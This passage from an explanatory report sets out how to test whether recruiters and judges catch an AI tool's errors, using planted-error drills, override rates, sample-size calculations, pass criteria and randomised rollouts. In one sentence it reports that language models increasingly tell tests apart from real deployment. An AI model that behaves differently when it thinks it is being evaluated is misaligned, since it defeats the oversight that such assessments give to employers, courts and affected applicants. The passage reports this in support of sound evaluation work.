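The employer also needs applications with known answers. It could ask several experienced recruiters to assess each one separately, with plenty of time, and keep only those they agree on. It would then plant mistakes in the tool's output, an exercise that Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. Following a planted mistake is over-reliance only if the recruiter would have done better alone, which the employer can check by comparing the results with those of the group without the tool. If recruiters without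 the tool get an application wrong as often as those who see a wrong recommendation, the mistakes are due to the difficulty of the case, not over-reliance.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for human oversight in which catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. An assessment should therefore include different kinds of errors.

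| Planted error | How a recruiter could detect it |
|---|---|
| The tool overlooks a forklift licence | By reading the résumé |
| The tool gives no credit for foreign qualifications | By reading the résumé, if she knows the qualification |
| The tool prefers one ethnic group among equally good applicants | Only by comparing many recommendations |

The error about foreign qualifications mainly affects immigrants. To test whether recruiters correct mistakes equally often for different groups, the employer can prepare two versions of an application that differ only in the applicant's name. Each recruiter sees one version, and the tool overlooks the same licence in both. If recruiters correct this for 60% of applicants with one set of names and 40% with the other, the mistake harms the second group more, even though the tool treated both alike.

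Planting an error in a live bail case could put someone in jail, so judges would have to decide past cases in a simulated session. If the test scored their decisions against what defendants did after release, it would leave out many of the people whom judges considered most dangerous, because they were never released. Planting an error of fact avoids this selective labels problem. If the report gives a defendant someone else's missed court date, the judge should notice it however the defendant later behaved.

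### What to measure

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, sorts people's responses into four kinds, by whether the advice was correct and whether they followed it. For the résumé tool, this gives two override rates, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. Asking people how much they trust the tool can't replace measuring these rates. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

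The employer must then recalculate the results using the tool's real error rate. Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong in the test, and recruiters override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 4% of the right ones.

| | In the test (20% wrong) | In use (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 80% correct | 95% correct |
| Recruiters with the tool | 84.8% correct | 93.2% correct |

The recruiters are ten times as likely to override the tool when it is wrong as when it is right. Their overrides would improve the decisions of a tool that is right 80% of the time, but not those of one that is right 95% of the time, for which the ratio would have to be above 19. An employer that reported only the accuracy measured in the test would conclude that its recruiters improved the tool's decisions, even though they would make those decisions worse after deployment.

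The assessment should also check whether recruiters know how much the tool influences them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* asked participants to rate this influence from 1 to 5. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* treats awareness as how accurately people recognise AI's influence on their own decisions. Testing that requires a measure of the actual influence, which the randomly assigned groups provide. If recruiters without the tool reject 60% of the applications it would reject, and recruiters with the tool reject 75%, the tool changed at least 15 in every 100 of those decisions. Recruiters who estimate that it changed three in every 100 are unaware of most of its influence.

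A language model that recruiters can question is harder to assess because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out in their paper on over-reliance, the usual measures assume a single recommendation that the user accepts or rejects. A recruiter may accept a model's summary of someone's career but disagree with its advice, or ask four follow-up questions before deciding. The employer can still compare final decisions between the groups and record whether recruiters opened the résumé. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so the employer should run the model in the test exactly as it will in ordinary use.

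Finally, the employer should repeat the measurements with new applications after one month and after three months, and again whenever the tool changes substantially. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about a specific configuration of model, task and users. Replacing the model changes the configuration, even if the name on the recruiter's screen stays the same.

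### How many cases the test needs

The number of wrong recommendations largely determines how precisely a test can measure whether recruiters catch them. For a proportion *p*, the number of cases needed to estimate it to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

The number of wrong recommendations required is largest when *p* is 50%. For a margin of 10 percentage points, it is then 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 96. Recruiters have to review many more than 96 applications to encounter that many wrong recommendations.

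| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Reviews needed | Time at 72 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,920 | 38 hours |
| 10% | 960 | 19 hours |
| 20% | 480 | 10 hours |

These figures assume that every review is independent. But careful recruiters catch more mistakes than careless ones, so ten reviews by the same person provide less information than ten by different people. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each recruiter sees and *ρ* measures how similar one recruiter's responses are to each other.

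Suppose *ρ* is 0.2 and each recruiter reviews 80 applications, of which four have a wrong recommendation. The multiplier is 1.6, so the test needs 154 wrong recommendations, about 3,070 reviews and 39 recruiters. If the employer plants enough errors to give each recruiter 16, the multiplier rises to 4 and the test needs 384 wrong recommendations, 1,920 reviews and 24 recruiters. Quadrupling the errors per recruiter reduces the number of recruiters needed by less than half. The planted errors must also differ from one another, because if all the recruiters see the same few, one that is unusually easy to spot will distort the result.

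Comparing groups of applicants requires a larger sample. To estimate the gap between two groups' correction rates to within 10 percentage points, recruiters need to see about 192 wrong recommendations for each group, before allowing for clustering. Few employers have enough recruiters for this, but a supplier could run the assessment with recruiters from several customers if those recruiters work in similar conditions.

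### Why planted errors can flatter reviewers

Planting errors makes a test cheaper, but making errors more common may also make recruiters more alert. The best evidence for this comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

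*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that they had seen one, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals. It was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the published results may exaggerate the effect. Recruiters seldom get such prompt feedback, so a change in the error rate may affect them less. Reading résumés also differs from searching images. But a recruiter who finds a mistake in every fifth recommendation during a test has more reason to keep looking than she would at work, where she might find one in twenty.

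Planted cases can change behaviour in the rest of the test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of ordinary trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, and telling students so afterwards, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Further experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets like the planted ones. Similarly, a test full of overlooked licences might show that recruiters are good at finding them but reveal little about how well they spot other mistakes. *Check the box!* also cites earlier research in which people who had met a system's errors during training checked it more afterwards.

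The employer can measure this effect by giving some recruiters recommendations with a 5% error rate and others recommendations with a 20% error rate. At the lower rate, 960 reviews would include 48 wrong recommendations, giving a margin of error of about 14 percentage points before allowing for clustering. That is enough to detect a large drop in vigilance. Too many errors would make the test less useful. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70–75% of the time. In the test portion of the radiologists' experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so its results describe how people respond to a poor aid.

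Planted cases may be more realistic after deployment. Becker and colleagues describe a system, required in airports in many countries, that projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners find out immediately when a weapon they spot is fictitious, and those whose monthly results are too low get more training. An employer could add fictitious applicants to its recruiters' ordinary work in the same way. The planted mistakes would not harm any real applicant if the employer removed the fictitious applicants before filling the shortlist.

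Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills with the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. They warn that drills can make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice or push them towards unmonitored AI tools, and they recommend explaining each drill afterwards. Telling recruiters in advance that fictitious applicants will appear, but not when, would be fairer than keeping the drill secret. Drills are better for measuring reliance than for correcting it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, for example, found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

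### Passing and failing

The employer should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible option. For the résumé tool, the criteria might be:

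| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions, recalculated for the tool's real error rate | Higher than without the tool, and no more than one point below the tool alone |
| Checkable errors that recruiters correct | At least 50%, even at the lower end of the 95% interval |
| Gap between groups in how often recruiters correct the same error | Under 20 points, even at the upper end of the interval |
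| The same measures after three months | All requirements still met |

The recruiters in the earlier example would fail. Their accuracy in use would be 1.8 points below the tool's, and they corrected only 40% of its errors. With a margin of 10 points, recruiters would have to correct about 60% of checkable errors to pass. The limit of 20 points between groups is lenient, but a stricter one would require a larger test. Halving the margin for that comparison to five points would raise the number of wrong recommendations needed from 192 to 768 per group.

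Choosing the percentages is a value judgement, so the employer shouldn't do it alone. The employer saves money if the tool passes, while applicants bear most of the harm from errors that recruiters miss. Employees' representatives, a regulator or an independent assessor could help choose them.

An employer can sometimes keep a tool after a failed test. If recruiters do better with the score alone than with the recommendation, the employer can drop the recommendation. If recruiters don't open the résumés and so miss licences that the tool overlooked, the employer can give them more time or ask the supplier to fix the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the tool doesn't harm their careers. After any of these changes, the employer would need to repeat the test with different applications,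 because its recruiters would recognise the old ones.

### What existing frameworks ask about people

Official frameworks cover the people who use a tool, but they mostly call for descriptions of how oversight will work. The US framework in the table comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

| Framework | Who carries it out | What it covers on the human side |
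|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act | The supplier, for hiring and consumer credit tools | Whether the design allows effective oversight, including awareness of automation bias |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment under the AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and lenders that score consumers | A description of how the user will carry out human oversight |
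| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to | Staff roles and proficiency, and documented processes for oversight |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal government departments | A questionnaire that sets an impact level; at the top two of four levels, a person must make the final decision |
| New York City's bias audit | An independent auditor | Nothing directly; it compares the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity |

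A résumé tool could pass a bias audit in New York without the auditor watching a recruiter use it. Canada requires human involvement for systems with a high impact level, and an assessment should test that safeguard. Private employers in the EU usually do not have to carry out a fundamental-rights assessment, but banks that score borrowers will have to once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a real test. Article 9 requires suppliers to test high-risk tools against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. These could include override rates, but the Act does not mention them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for suppliers and employers. Its questions on automation bias cover which design choices reduce the bias, whether specific measures limit over-reliance, and whether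 more than one person oversees each case. An employer could answer all three by describing its arrangements, without knowing whether they work.

Langer and colleagues contrast such checklists with experiments in which overseers use the system and researchers count the errors they catch. A checklist might include whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have satisfied a similar item about discrimination, but the warning did not make them resist the biased tool. Experiments, however, need money and specialists, their results may not apply to other workplaces, and they may need repeating after each update. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment where the checklist's results are unclear. For tools that affect people's jobs or liberty, the evidence on warnings is a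 reason to make the experiment routine, at least for each supplier's main version.

NIST's pilot programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, combines tests of the model, attempts to make it misbehave, and field tests in which people use it under roughly ordinary conditions. The pilot used language models for everyday tasks such as planning meals, so it provides a method but no evidence about recruiters or judges.

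Researchers had proposed similar evaluations earlier. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) adds a layer for human interaction to tests of what a model can do, and recommends studying people in real settings as well as in experiments. To reduce the cost, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues suggest that developers automatically check a model's output for features that experiments have shown to change people's decisions. For example, if recruiters turned out to follow wrong rejections more often when these came with a confident written reason, a supplier could check each new version for such reasons before running another experiment.

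### Staged introduction

A court or employer could instead introduce the tool in a few places at a time, in random order. Suppose a state with 12 courts adds the tool in three more each quarter. During the first three quarters, evaluators can compare the courts using the tool with those still waiting for it. Judges decide real cases under their usual pressures, so the results don't depend on assuming that people behave in a test as they do at work.

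With only 12 courts, one unusually strict judge could distort the result. Randomising individual cases, as in the Dane County trial, gives a more precise comparison. However, the same judge then decides cases with and without scores, and may learn to guess the missing scores. In their randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, Imai and colleagues could also record all the information each judge had, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the score from differences between cases.

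A staged introduction can't replace the earlier assessment. It shows whether decisions changed, but the right answers are often unknown, and nobody should plant errors in live bail cases to test whether judges catch them. A staged introduction also needs many cases. Even a trial that randomises individual cases needs about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in new arrests from 15% to 13% of defendants. The interim Dane County data that Imai analysed covered 1,891 cases in total. The two methods therefore work best in sequence, with a staged introduction only for tools that pass the earlier assessment.

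The main ethical objection to a randomised trial in bail is that defendants can't refuse to take part, and random assignment may affect whether they go home. Withholding the tool from half the defendants looks unfair if officials believe it helps judges, and giving it to the other half looks worse if they fear it makes judges harsher. The defendants also gain little from the research, which will mainly benefit people arrested later.

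The objection is weaker when nobody has good evidence about which arrangement is better. Dane County's interim results did not support the commissioner's confidence in the PSA. Introducing the tool everywhere at once would also have been an experiment on defendants, but without a comparison group to show its effects. The trial randomised only what the commissioner saw, and he still decided every case. Imai points out that this design is possible even where the law requires a human decision. Randomly letting the tool decide some cases alone would be much harder to justify, and Imai's method for assessing the tool alone makes that less necessary.

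A court that runs such a trial should announce it, tell defence lawyers which cases are in it, and let judges obtain any underlying fact, such as a missed court date, whether or not they see the score. An independent committee should review the results at fixed times and be able to end the trial early if one group is clearly faring worse. The court should also commit in advance to withdrawing the tool if it fails, because otherwise it would be experimenting on defendants when the results could not change what it did.
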